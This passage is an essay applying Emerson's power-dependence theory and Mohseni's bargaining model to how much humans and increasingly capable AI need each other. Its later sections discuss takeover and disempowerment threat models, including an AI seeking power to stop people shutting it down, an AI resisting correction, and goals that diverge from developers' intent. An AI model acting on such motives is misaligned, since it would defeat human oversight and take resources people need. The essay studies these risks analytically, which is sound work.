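# Emerson's four balancing operations applied to humans facing more capable AI

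## Emerson's theory of power and its four ways of restoring balance

Power-dependence theory explains why one party can get another to do things it would rather not do. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. A lender has much power over a builder who badly needs a loan and cannot get one elsewhere, but little over a builder with five other offers. From this premise Emerson derived exactly four changes, which he called balancing operations, that can move an unequal relation toward equality. The weaker party can come to want less of what the stronger party supplies, or it can find other sources. The stronger party can come to want more of what the weaker party supplies, or it can lose its other sources.

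The theory led to a large body of research on exchange, first between people and then between organisations, and it is still in use. Julie Battilana and Tiziana Casciaro, professors of organisational behaviour, based their book *Power, for All* on it, according to *A transactional approach to power* in the magazine strategy+business.

Emerson asked what could restore balance between persons or groups when one side needs the other much more than it is needed in return. His examples included children, lovers and labourers, but the question also applies to people who now rely on AI systems that outperform them at a growing range of work. No published work appears to have applied all four balancing operations to people and AI systems. Doing so extends the theory beyond Emerson's evidence, which concerns people in groups.

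### Power as a property of a relation

Emerson began by objecting that his colleagues treated power as something a person or group has. A researcher would ask who held power in a town, rank the residents, and call the ranking the town's power structure. But the same person often dominates one acquaintance and gives way to another, and there may be no consistent ranking. For example, X may dominate Y and Y may dominate Z, while Z dominates X. Emerson therefore argued that calling X powerful is meaningless unless we specify over whom.

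Emerson kept personal traits, skills and possessions out of the theory. Wealth, for example, may be decisive in one relation and irrelevant in another, so no general statement about power can rest on it. The theory instead describes the tie between two actors. An actor can be a person or a group, so the same definitions cover two friends, a firm and its employee, or a pair of states.

In Emerson's theory, the stronger party is the less dependent one. Emerson did not apply this to AI, but it implies that greater ability does not by itself make an AI system the stronger party. A system that reads scans better than any radiologist has power over a hospital only to the extent that the hospital wants those readings and would struggle to get them elsewhere. Ability still matters, perhaps enormously, because it affects what people want and where else they can get it.

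### Dependence, power and the two equations

One actor depends on another when the other's actions help it reach its goals. Its dependence rises with motivational investment, which is how much it wants those goals, and falls with availability, which is how easily it can reach them outside the relation.

Emerson meant both terms broadly. Goals include rewards that a person gets from a relationship without consciously seeking them. Availability covers every other way of reaching the goal, especially through other relationships, and must take into account how burdensome those alternatives are. An employee who could take a similar job nearby depends less on the present employer than one whose only other offer requires a long commute.

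Willard Waller, an American sociologist, had already observed in 1938 that the partner in a courting couple who is less interested in continuing has more power. Emerson's definition adds outside options, so a suitor who is deeply in love may still be hard to push around if other partners are available.

Emerson defines the power of actor A over actor B as the amount of resistance in B that A can potentially overcome. The word "potentially" matters because power shows only when A makes a demand that B would otherwise refuse. A relation can be very unequal for a long time without anyone noticing if no such demand comes up. What A supplies to B also doesn't limit the kind of thing A can ask for in return. In Emerson's example, B depends on A for love and respect, and A then draws B into crime.

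Write Pab for A's power over B, and Dba for B's dependence on A. The theory then comes down to two equations:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

Emerson noted that this resembles supply and demand, with availability as the supply and motivational investment as the demand. He preferred the term "dependence" because it also applies to relations outside markets. A child's dependence on a playmate differs from a nation's dependence on its treaty partners only in motive.

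There are two equations because each party usually depends on the other. When Dab and Dba are equal, the relation is balanced, but each party still has power over the other. Emerson compared two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the accomplices in a notorious 1924 murder. Both relations may be balanced, yet the friends can ask little of each other, while each accomplice had so much power over the other that one might speak of the relation itself controlling both.

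Describing a relation therefore takes two measures, power advantage and cohesion. A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over it (Pab − Pba), which equals B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B (Dba − Dab). Cohesion is the average of the two dependences. Gulati and Sytch (2007), who studied how car makers deal with their suppliers, use the sum instead of the average, which changes only the scale. They point out that both measures can rise together, making a relation more lopsided and more binding. They argue that most later research pursued power advantage and neglected cohesion.

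### Cost reduction, which leaves the imbalance alone

Emerson thought unbalanced relations were unstable. A party with a power advantage tends to discover it and use it, which hurts the weaker party and gives them a reason to change the relation.

Emerson illustrates this with an example from the courtship of his day. A young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to date. A young man takes her out occasionally but also sees other women, so she needs him more than he needs her. He discovers this and makes sexual advances that her values forbid. She can relieve the strain either by revising her values so that giving in no longer troubles her, or by giving up on dating and putting her energy into a career.

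Only the second course reduces his power, because if she stops caring about dates, he has little left to withhold. Revising her values deals with one painful demand but leaves her just as exposed to the next. Emerson called this first response cost reduction, a change of values that makes the stronger party's demands less painful without changing the power advantage.

Emerson suggested that cost reduction might explain the seemingly painless submission of people in low castes and the way children take over their parents' rules. He counted a factory's drive for cheaper production as the same process in an economic setting. Cost reduction also occurs in balanced relations, where it tends to make the tie deeper and more durable. It is not a fault, but it is easy to mistake for a remedy because the weaker party feels better and complains less. Whether the balance of power has changed depends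 on what the weaker party still wants and where else it could go.

### Deriving the four operations

Suppose that A is the stronger party and B the weaker, so that Dba is larger than Dab. Closing the gap means lowering B's dependence on A or raising A's dependence on B. Each dependence has two variables behind it, and each variable can help in only one direction:

1. B's motivational investment falls.
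2. B's alternatives improve.
3. A's motivational investment rises.
4. A's alternatives shrink.

The number four thus follows logically from Emerson's definitions and is only as sound as they are. Someone who starts from a different idea of power will get a different list. Peter Blau's later reformulation, for instance, includes force among the ways to escape another's power. Emerson's further suggestion that each of the four operations corresponds to a familiar social process is an empirical claim.

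Emerson illustrated the operations with children at play. A and B are equally keen on playing together and equally good at it, and neither has another playmate. They take turns, and neither gives orders. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. A and B have not changed, but their relation is now unequal because A has somebody else to play with. Emerson expected A to gradually become dominant. B will more often go without company and more often agree to whatever A proposes, and both will come to see themselves in line with these roles, even if nobody intends or understands the change.

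**Withdrawal** occurs when B loses interest in playing with others at all, which lowers B's dependence and therefore A's power. The change happens within B and needs nobody else's cooperation, but B gives up something that used to be a pleasure. Emerson presumed that withdrawal would happen when circumstances blocked the other three operations. He also saw it in the lowered ambitions of oppressed people, and his examples show that a balanced relation can be a sad one.

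**Alternatives.** B may find other playmates. Emerson called this extending the power network, which he defined as two or more relations that share an actor. If B befriends a newcomer, D, the children form a line, C–A–B–D. A and B are now balanced because each has one other friend, but C has only A to turn to and D has only B. If B befriends C instead, the network closes into a triangle in which everyone has two possible playmates and every relation is balanced. Emerson inferred that networks of this kind tend to close.

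Later work on networks supports Emerson's reading of the line. Bozzo and Franceschet (2018), in *A theory on power in networks*, look at cases where dealing with one neighbour rules out dealing with another at the same time. In these cases, having alternative partners gives an actor less power when those partners have good alternatives themselves. In a line of three, the middle actor is strong because it can leave out either of the others, and neither of them has anyone else to deal with. In a line of four, the two middle actors share the advantage, and each is weaker than the middle actor in a line of three. In a line of five, the actor at the centre is weak because each of its neighbours can deal instead with an actor at the end of the line who has no other partner.

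The same operation works on monopolies. If a single lender serves every builder in a town, the builders are ready for a second, much as B was ready for a new friend. Emerson also pointed to the Hopi, whose children have many "mothers" in the extended family and so do not depend entirely on one person. He left open whether the custom arose for that reason.

**Status** can restore balance by making A want more from B. Emerson illustrated this operation with larger groups, but it also applies to the playground. B might admire A's daring, or let A be captain, until A misses B's company when B is away. The usual method is recognition, which can range from flattery to higher pay. Prestige works especially well because many recipients prize it and the giver gives up little. By honouring its most valued members, a group gains influence over the people who could most easily leave it. Emerson demonstrated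 this with a table of invented figures for a group of five.

**Coalition.** A may lose its other sources. In the playground, B and C go to A together and will play only as a pair. A could previously choose between two playmates but now has one, a "collective actor" made up of both children.

Coalition is easy to confuse with the friendship between B and C that closes the triangle, and Emerson conceded that the two may look much alike in behaviour. If B and C are only friends, A takes no part in what they do together. Each can turn to the other when A is difficult, but A can still deal with them one at a time. If they act as one, they may have no more fun without A than before, but A can no longer set one aside in favour of the other. Friendship therefore lowers A's power over them, while coalition raises their power over A. Unlike friendship, coalition also requires that B and C be able to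 enjoy together whatever A provides. A game for three meets this condition, but a ride on the back of A's bicycle does not, and two children who each want the ride have a reason to abandon the coalition.

Emerson's large-scale example of coalition formation was organised labour, and he read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a call to form a coalition. He also treated coalition as the basis of every organised group. On this view, a norm is a demand that the other members would jointly back against anyone who broke it, and authority is power that such backing both creates and limits. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor.

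The theory does not predict which of the four operations will occur, or in what combination. Emerson stated explicitly that any such prediction must come from studying the particular case.

### What Emerson's two experiments found

Emerson tested some of these propositions in two experiments on groups, using a member's conformity to measure the group's power over that member. Conformity rose with the member's motivational investment in the group and fell with the member's acceptance in other groups, which supports both parts of his definition of dependence.

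In groups where membership turned over, conformity was high among the most valued members as well as the least valued. Highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too, which is surprising because those members could most easily leave. Emerson took this as support for the status operation, in which the group gives special rewards to the members it is most likely to lose. They come to depend on those rewards, and the group gains power over them.

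He also found that the weak formed coalitions to control the strong, and that within a coalition the largest rewards went to the member who depended on it least. So a coalition also has an internal balance of power.

Emerson's 1962 article gives only these outcomes, with no procedure or figures. He published the experiments separately in 1964. The outcomes show that several effects ran in the direction the theory predicts, but not how large the effects were or whether the theory holds between nations or firms.

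### A worked example, and two kinds of balance

A small calculation makes the operations easier to compare, but Emerson supplied no formula for it. He claimed only that dependence rises with investment and falls with availability, and he held that exactly how the two combine is an empirical question. The calculation here assumes, for illustration, that dependence equals investment divided by availability, and all the numbers are also assumed.

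A clinic buys readings of its scans from an outside supplier. The arithmetic is the same whether the supplier is a firm of radiologists or an AI system. The clinic wants the readings badly (8) and has few other ways to get them (2), so its dependence is 8/2 = 4. The supplier wants the clinic's business moderately (4) and has a fair number of other customers (4), so its dependence is 4/4 = 1. Each side's power equals the other's dependence, so the supplier has a power advantage of 4 − 1 = 3. Any one of the four operations can remove this advantage.

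| What changes | Clinic's dependence | Supplier's dependence | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8/2 = 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 2.5 |
| Withdrawal: the clinic's investment falls from 8 to 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternatives: the clinic's availability rises from 2 to 8 | 8/8 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Status: the supplier's investment rises from 4 to 16 | 4 | 16/4 = 4 | 4 |
| Coalition: the supplier's availability falls from 4 to 1 | 4 | 4/1 = 4 | 4 |

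The sizes of these changes depend on the formula. If dependence were investment minus availability, the clinic would start at 6 and the supplier at 0. A coalition that took away all of the supplier's other customers would raise the supplier's dependence only to 4, so making the two equally dependent would require a second operation. Emerson claimed only the directions of the changes, which are the same under either formula.

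Researchers have since proposed other formulas. Bozzo and Franceschet set an actor's power equal to the sum of the reciprocals of its neighbours' powers, so weak neighbours add more than strong ones. This equation has no solution for a line of three actors. If the middle actor's power is x, each end has power 1/x, so x must equal x + x, which is impossible for any nonzero x. Bozzo and Franceschet avoid this by altering the network slightly, for example by granting every actor a little power that does not come from its position. Their basic equation also has no separate term for how much actors want what others offer, which is half of Emerson's definition.

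The table also simplifies by changing one variable at a time while holding the other three fixed. Emerson doubted that the variables stay independent over time. He thought people come to value what has been scarce, and he asked whether society esteems physicists more than plumbers because physicists contribute more or because they are harder to replace. A clinic that finds a second source of readings might also come to value the readings less after some years.

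The contrast in the last column holds whichever formula is used. Withdrawal and new alternatives lower the clinic's dependence to the supplier's level, while status and coalition raise the supplier's dependence to the clinic's. All four operations end in equality, but when both sides have a dependence of 1, either could end the relationship without much harm. When both are at 4, a break would hurt both badly, and each can put heavy pressure on the other.

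The limited evidence on firms suggests that this difference matters. Gulati and Sytch combined fieldwork with a survey of the purchasing relationships of two large American car makers. The greater the total dependence between a manufacturer and a supplier, the better the relationship performed for the manufacturer, partly because the two did more work jointly and exchanged better information. The manufacturer did worse where it held the advantage over its supplier, although Gulati and Sytch had predicted that it would do better. An advantage on the supplier's side made no difference to the manufacturer. The study measured performance only for the manufacturer, so it cannot show how the suppliers fared.

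A firm can escape a troublesome dependence by merging with the company it depends on. Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers and acquisitions between industries among American public companies from 1985 to 2000 and found that the same two dimensions had opposite effects. High mutual dependence made such mergers more likely, while a large power imbalance made them less likely, presumably because the weaker firm had the most to gain from a merger and the stronger firm had little reason to agree to one.

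## What people and AI systems need from each other

A clinic that buys scan readings from a firm of radiologists knows who the other party is. If an AI system reads the scans, the other party could be that system, the company that runs it, or AI systems as a whole. Emerson's equations apply to any of them, as long as each party wants something from the other and has better or worse ways of getting it elsewhere. But the choice of party changes what the four balancing operations mean in practice.

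### Who the stronger party might be

Today the company that owns an AI system is usually the best candidate for the other party in people's relationship with it. The company sets the price, chooses its customers and can switch the system off, and it clearly has goals. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models trade among people and AI agents, and uses a single "agent" to represent all the AI agents that one technology company owns.

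*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It points out that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with very little human involvement. A state counts as an actor because of its position and its effects, whether or not it has a mind, and the paper applies the same reasoning to AI. But its examples don't settle whether the system or its owner holds the power. A bank that hands its loan decisions to an AI system can usually resume making them itself, and the applicant still depends on the bank.

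Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats all AI systems in use at a given time, including copies and variants of the same model, as one party. Emerson would count them as one actor only if they acted as one. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may well bargain as a single party. Systems from rival developers may not, and then people can play several suppliers off against one another.

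None of these works discusses Emerson's operations, but his definitions yield a different version of each operation for each candidate:

| Operation | One AI system | The company that runs it | All AI systems acting as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | People want less of what this system supplies | People want less of what the company's products supply | People want less of everything that AI supplies |
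| Alternatives | Another model, even one from the same company | A rival's model, or human experts | Human experts and tools without AI |
| Status | Something this system's behaviour shows it to pursue | Revenue, reputation, good staff | Something AI systems generally pursue and people can supply |
| Coalition | The system's users and operators act together | Customers, staff, suppliers or governments act together | Everyone who supplies some necessary input acts together |

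Whether we measure dependence on one AI company or on AI as a whole matters most when we consider alternatives. A clinic that splits its scans between two AI companies depends less on each company, but just as much on AI.

### Why greater ability is not yet power over people

Emerson's theory already separates ability from power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws a similar distinction between two senses of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not, which is close to Emerson's definition. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more as a result, but the patients can also do more, and nobody loses any power.

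Bales uses this distinction to criticize a quick argument that AI will disempower humans. The argument is that money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so AI systems with goals will tend to acquire them and become powerful, and when one side gains power another must lose it. But the premises about money and computers concern the power to do things, while the conclusion requires power over people. Even power over people can be harmless, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

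A better argument has to say why AI systems would want power over people. Bales suggests that they might want to use human labour, or to stop people from shutting them down. A system with these motives must be strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that their labour is worthless to it and their interference no threat. Bales calls this range a Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether AI will ever be in it. Even in that range, trade may serve an AI system better than force, as it often does between nations, because people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

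People could also lose out without anyone controlling them, if AI systems acquired so much land, energy and material that too little remained. Whether they would depends largely on how broad their goals are. A system that aims only to advise on a single share trade within the next minute has little use for more resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more. In Bales's view, the existing arguments that AI will have such broad goals, and the capability to achieve them, are speculative, so radical disempowerment remains an unsettled possibility. Disempowerment could also be partial. People might keep most of the Earth and live well there while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, leaving people with no say in most of what civilisation did.

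Emerson's theory handles demands well but competition for resources less well. If a company can make its customers accept new terms, it is because they would lose something by refusing. But a family that cannot afford electricity because data centres have bid up the price has not given in to any demand. Describing the family's position requires knowing what each side is left with when the other takes what it can, which bargaining theory can represent.

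### What it means for an AI system to want something

Motivational investment is one of the two components of dependence, so the theory applies to an AI system only if the system wants something. This condition is easily met when the stronger party is a company, but when it is the AI itself, we need a definition of "want" that does not rest on guesses about inner experience.

Mohseni infers a population's preferences from what its members reliably do, as economists do with shoppers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to keep its queen, whether or not the program feels anything. The only facts Mohseni needs about AI systems are that they act as if they pursue goals and that these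 goals can differ from the ones their developers intended. Researchers have observed both.

The usage of Emerson, which covers unconscious rewards and groups with no single mind, is almost as undemanding.

On a more demanding view, nothing can really have goals unless it "gives a damn," in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, and that requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales grants that this should shift our views somewhat but doesn't find it decisive. Future systems might meet the condition, and a system that merely selects actions because they promote some outcome may cause the same trouble without meeting it.

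Under the behavioural reading, people can also test, at least in principle, whether an AI system wants something. If it behaves the same way whatever people offer or withhold, it has no want that they can serve, and Emerson's status operation cannot be applied to it. People's bargaining power would then have to come from what the system's owner wants.

### What AI systems and their makers need from people now

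In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI might need nothing from people. They define self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, with the mines, factories, power plants and robots to support it, that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Neither thinks it exists now, and they differ by decades about when it might arrive. Much of their discussion is in effect a list of what AI still gets from people.

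Much of what AI systems need from people is manual work. People build the data centres, and too few have the right skills. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reported that a shortage of skilled labour could slow construction even though billions of dollars were available for it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reported that in the American states where data centres are going up fastest, pay for skilled tradespeople is growing faster than pay in homebuilding. Emerson's theory would predict this when a buyer badly wants something scarce. The higher pay benefits electricians but leaves people hoping to buy a house worse off.

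Lee also points to work that is hard to automate because it is scattered and irregular, such as logging, mining, replacing cables on telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces. A robot may do 99% of such a job and still need a person on site for the rest, so somebody has to be at the mine if a resource comes from Chile. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could fill the gaps, with AI instructing them through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. The workers' leverage would depend on the kind of work they do as well as how many are needed. People who only follow instructions are easy to replace and undercut, so they have little leverage however much AI systems need the work.

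Chips are a narrower need. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips that AI companies design, and Cotra calls it the bottleneck. Much of what its staff know isn't in textbooks. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, even with the machines and manuals. Cotra replies that firms have good commercial reasons to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a capable enough system could work out much of it by reading and experimenting.

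If Cotra is right, knowledge and data are unusual things to bargain with, because supplying them helps to end the need for them. An employer must pay for a miner's labour again every day, but an AI company that has recorded a skill well enough to train a system on it need not go back to the person who had it.

AI also needs electricity, from plants and lines that people run and repair. Its makers need legal permission, as well as money from customers and investors. Lee gives regulatory approval as one reason driverless taxis, which already work, will take years to spread. Money and permission are mainly the company's needs. An AI population acting for itself would need them only to get electricity, chips and repairs, so anyone who relies on money or permission for leverage is relying on the company staying in charge.

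### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni built a model to find out when people and AI would both be better off together than apart. The paper does not cite Emerson, but the model also depends on what each side could do without the other.

The two sides divide one unit of resources, which stands for land, energy, materials and anything else both can use. People get a share x, and the AI population gets the rest.

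What people make of their share depends on how productive resources are in human hands, written s. The human payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

People's payoff rises with their share of the resources, though each addition adds less than the last. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so the human no-interaction baseline is a payoff of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises s. If s reaches 4, people need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, because 4 × 0.25 = 1.

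The AI population uses its share of resources to produce output toward its own goals. Its capability, κ, is its output per unit of resources. It reaches this level only if people receive at least the minimum share needed to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, its output drops to a fraction θ of the full amount, called AI independence. θ ranges from 0, where the AI population can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it can produce just as much without them. Its no-interaction baseline is what it would produce with all the resources and no human contribution. The baseline covers only production from now on, so the fact that people built the AI population doesn't affect it.

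If the two sides fail to agree, each is left with its disagreement point, which can be worse than the no-interaction baseline. People lose a fraction δ of the payoff they had before AI, and the AI population loses a fraction γ of its full potential output. These losses can occur without fighting. People would lose if an AI population that no longer deals with them outbid them for land and energy, or if they had let their old skills go. For example, a hospital that dismissed its radiologists when it bought an AI system, and then lost the system, would be worse off than before the purchase.

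Mohseni assumes, using a rule drawn from the mathematician John Nash, that the two sides settle on the share that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points, with each gain weighted by bargaining power. Bargaining power is narrower here than power is in Emerson, because dependence enters separately, through the disagreement points. It covers other advantages, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. The two sides need not literally negotiate, provided that each side's conduct affects the other and the division reflects what each would be left with without an agreement.

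Emerson's operations have rough counterparts in this model, although Mohseni does not draw the comparison. An AI population has a lower θ if it comes to want something only people can supply, or if it loses its other sources of what people supply. People have a lower δ if they keep human experts in practice, or if they never come to rely on AI for some purpose.

Emerson, however, judged success by whether dependence was equal, while Mohseni judges it by whether each side is better off than it would be without the other. Two parties can depend on each other equally and both be worse off for it, and a very unequal relation can still benefit the weaker party.

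### How far exchange can protect people

Suppose the AI population has no concern for human welfare and gives people resources only in return for their help. With that help, and a human share of x, it produces κ(1 − x). Without it, it has all the resources but produces only κθ. The deal is worth making only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it will give up is 1 − θ. People, for their part, gain only if they get more than the share that restores their old standard of living. Both sides can therefore end up above their baselines only while

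θ < 1 − (the share people need)

If sustaining human work takes a larger share than restoring the old standard of living, the larger share goes into the formula.

With s = 4, people need 0.25 of the resources, so a deal is possible only if independence θ is below 0.75. At θ = 0.6, if people get 0.3 of the resources, the AI population produces 0.7κ instead of the 0.6κ it could produce alone, and the human payoff is about 0.70 instead of 0.63. At θ = 0.8, giving people even 0.25 would leave the AI population with 0.75κ, less than the 0.8κ it could have without them.

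Capability, κ, cancels out of the condition because it multiplies both what the AI population gains from the deal and what it could have alone. A vastly more capable AI that still needed people for half its output would have as much reason to pay them as a weak one. Exchange would stop protecting people if AI learned to do without them.

Even when a deal could benefit both people and AI, the one they reach may not. For example, suppose that θ = 0.5, which is well within the limit, that people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed, and that a share of 0.05 is enough to sustain human work. An AI population with nearly all the bargaining power would then offer people about 0.095 of the resources. That matches their disagreement point, so they have no reason to refuse, but it leaves them half as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni solved the model at 16,384 combinations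 of parameter values and found that the condition for a mutually beneficial exchange held at 62% of them, but such an exchange resulted at only 37%. Bargaining power accounted for the gap. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

People could also get more by being able to do damage. If they can destroy a fraction γ of the AI population's potential output, the most it will concede rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. At full independence, people who need a quarter of the resources would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of that output. As AI capability grows, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of output, so destroying 5 units removes half of a full output of 10 but only a twentieth of 100. If only threats kept people above their baseline, the AI population would be better off had people never existed, so Mohseni does not count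 such a relation as mutually beneficial.

### The objection from comparative advantage

Many economists would expect people to remain useful even to an AI that was better at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, written for a general audience, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued that what matters is who gives up least by doing a task, since even a very able producer has limited capacity.

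In Smith's example, one unit of computing power can do a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200. It still pays to leave the appointment to the human, because using the computer for it would sacrifice $2,000 of engineering. Smith thinks more computing power would not remove this effect, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it and will always have to choose among them.

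Mohseni accepts that people may always add something, but replies that they must add enough. Smith's figures can be put into the model, though neither author does this. The total is $2,200 with the human doctor and $2,000 without one, so θ is about 0.91. An AI population that cared nothing for people would give up at most 9% of the resources to keep the doctor at work. People who needed 25% would fall below their old standard of living while still holding a comparative advantage. The 9% would be enough only if AI made resources more than eleven times as productive in human hands.

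Competition among AI systems does not remove this limit. If several of them bid for human help, they may raise the human share to as much as 1 − θ, but none has a reason to offer more.

Other writers have made the same criticism without using the model. *Why I'm worried about job loss* accepts that human labour will keep some value in some arrangement, but points out that this implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

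Smith had also raised the case of horses, which lost out because they competed with other uses for urban land and for the time of the people who looked after them. Comparative advantage protects the weaker producer when the stronger one faces a limit that does not apply to both, such as a shortage of computing power, but not when both compete for the same resource. Smith wrote that if more energy were all it took to make more AI, it could make economic sense to starve people to make more of it. Smith thought this unlikely, partly because chip factories keep getting more expensive for reasons that have little to do with energy, and partly because governments would step in. In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith puts more weight on the danger of competition for the same resources and recommends legal limits to prevent data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

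The essay also assumes that people own the AI, so its profits go to people. In that case the owners are the stronger party, and whether everyone else does well depends on how the owners treat them or on taxes. This is much closer to present conditions than an independent AI population is, and under those conditions, Smith's and Mohseni's arguments are largely compatible.

Cai and colleagues question whether people gain from trading with a superior AI. In their model a fixed stock of money circulates, and an agent that spends on others gets the money back only if they buy from it. Suppose a person gets 1 unit of value from each dollar spent on their own production and 1.5 from each dollar spent on an AI's, and the AI spends everything it receives on the person's products. A person who buys only from the AI ends up holding half of all the money and gets 0.75 in each round, while one who spends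 only on their own production gets 1. Buying from the AI is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the value of a dollar. In some of their cases with three or more agents, the weaker ones buy nothing from far more powerful ones, and the powerful ones contribute nothing to them. Cai and colleagues assume that spending patterns stay fixed and that trade does not expand the stock of money, so the result shows that gains from trade with a superior AI are not automatic, without showing that they are unlikely.

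### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once the AI population loses nothing by doing without people, and people cannot seriously damage it, it will leave them enough only if it cares how they fare. Mohseni represents this care as the AI population's alignment, α, which is the weight of human welfare in its payoff. Its goal output has the remaining weight, 1 − α. At α = 0 the AI population is indifferent to people, and at α = 1 it cares only about their welfare.

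To leave people the share they need, a fully independent AI population must give up output equal to κ times that share. In return it gets the satisfaction of people being at their baseline of 0.63. The exchange is acceptable to it only if

α ≥ κ × (share needed) / (κ × (share needed) + 0.63)

With a share of 0.25 and a capability of 10, this is 2.5/3.13, or 0.80. With a capability of 100 it is 25/25.63, or 0.98. These are lower limits that hold for any way of dividing the gains. Mohseni also derives the exact requirement for an AI population that has all the bargaining power, which is somewhat higher:

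| Capability (κ) | Productivity in human hands (s) | Share people need | Alignment required, at least | Alignment required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The numbers depend on the units chosen for the model's two payoffs, so a figure such as 0.98 does not describe any real system. But in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability rises, if everything else stays the same.

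The table's last row represents the reply that growth will reduce the share of resources people need. If resources become ten times as productive in human hands while AI becomes ten times as capable, people need a tenth of the share they needed before, and the required alignment does not rise. Mohseni accepts this but adds that an indifferent AI has no reason to meet people's needs, however small they are. If α is 0 and people have no leverage, every unit of resources left to them is a loss to the AI. There may also be a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs.

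So the reply works only for an AI that cares somewhat, and how much it must care depends on how much it values additional resources. Mohseni calls a goal insatiable if, as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people. Running as many computations as possible could be such a goal, while keeping one city's water clean probably is not. This distinction resembles Bales's between broad and narrow goals. In the cases Mohseni modelled where independence, bargaining power and human losses from disagreement were all high, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it did not.

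An AI with satiable goals might still resist correction. If people value being able to correct it, as well as having enough to live on, it must care about them somewhat before it will accept their control. Mohseni finds that the more reliably human control leads to correction, the more the AI has to care, because it has more to lose by submitting. The amount of care required does not grow with the AI's capability.

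An AI that neither needed people nor cared about them might leave them alone. In that case δ is 0 and people keep what they had before AI. Mohseni agrees, and notes that the relationship would then end without harm. The AI would do harm only if it wanted resources that people are using, which an AI with insatiable goals would.

### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves what follows from given values of independence, bargaining power and the losses from disagreement, but explicitly assumes how these values change as AI improves. The paper assumes that more capable AI will be more independent and have more bargaining power, that people will stand to lose more if bargaining fails, and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what AI can produce. The claim that the required alignment approaches 1 also depends on the assumption that AI goals are insatiable.

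Treating each side as a single party is also a simplification. Mohseni relaxes it in some results, but the exchange condition compares one AI population with one human population. Where rival companies own the AI and people have conflicting interests, humanity may be better off on average while most people are worse off.

The exchange condition depends most on the assumption about independence. That assumption is plausible because companies profit from automating whatever still requires people, and robots that could build and repair the chip supply chain would remove much of the remaining need for them. The shortage of tradespeople shows that people are still needed now, but Mohseni gives no estimate of θ, and we cannot derive one from a shortage in one occupation. θ also may not approach 1. In the past, automation created new tasks for people as it removed old ones. If it continues to create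 tasks that AI cannot do without people, AI could become far more capable and still have to pay for human help.

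## Withdrawal: needing AI less

If AI systems come to depend less on people, people can try to need AI less. This is withdrawal, the first of Emerson's operations, and people can do it without anyone else's agreement. But it requires them to stop wanting what AI provides, and people usually have good reasons for what they want.

### What counts as withdrawal

Someone might ask an AI system how to answer every difficult message from family and colleagues. The table shows how Emerson's definitions apply to four ways this person might change.

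| The person... | What changes | Power over the person |
|---|---|---|
| decides that most messages need no careful answer | Motivational investment falls (withdrawal) | Falls |
| stops asking for a month, but still feels unable to answer alone | Only use | Stays the same |
| learns to write the answers, or asks a friend | Availability rises (alternatives) | Falls |
| comes to feel that the AI system's choices are right, and stops minding | Values (cost reduction) | Stays the same |

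Giving up AI is therefore not enough. People who boycott it while still needing it remain as dependent on it as before, and they may return on worse terms.

A person's own skill counts as an alternative to AI, but in practice skill and withdrawal go together. Much of what AI supplies is speed and ease, so someone who goes back to writing unaided must be able to write and must also want speed and ease less than before.

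Cost reduction can look just like withdrawal from the outside. The difference appears only when the AI system is unavailable or its owner asks for something new.

### How much some users already rely on AI

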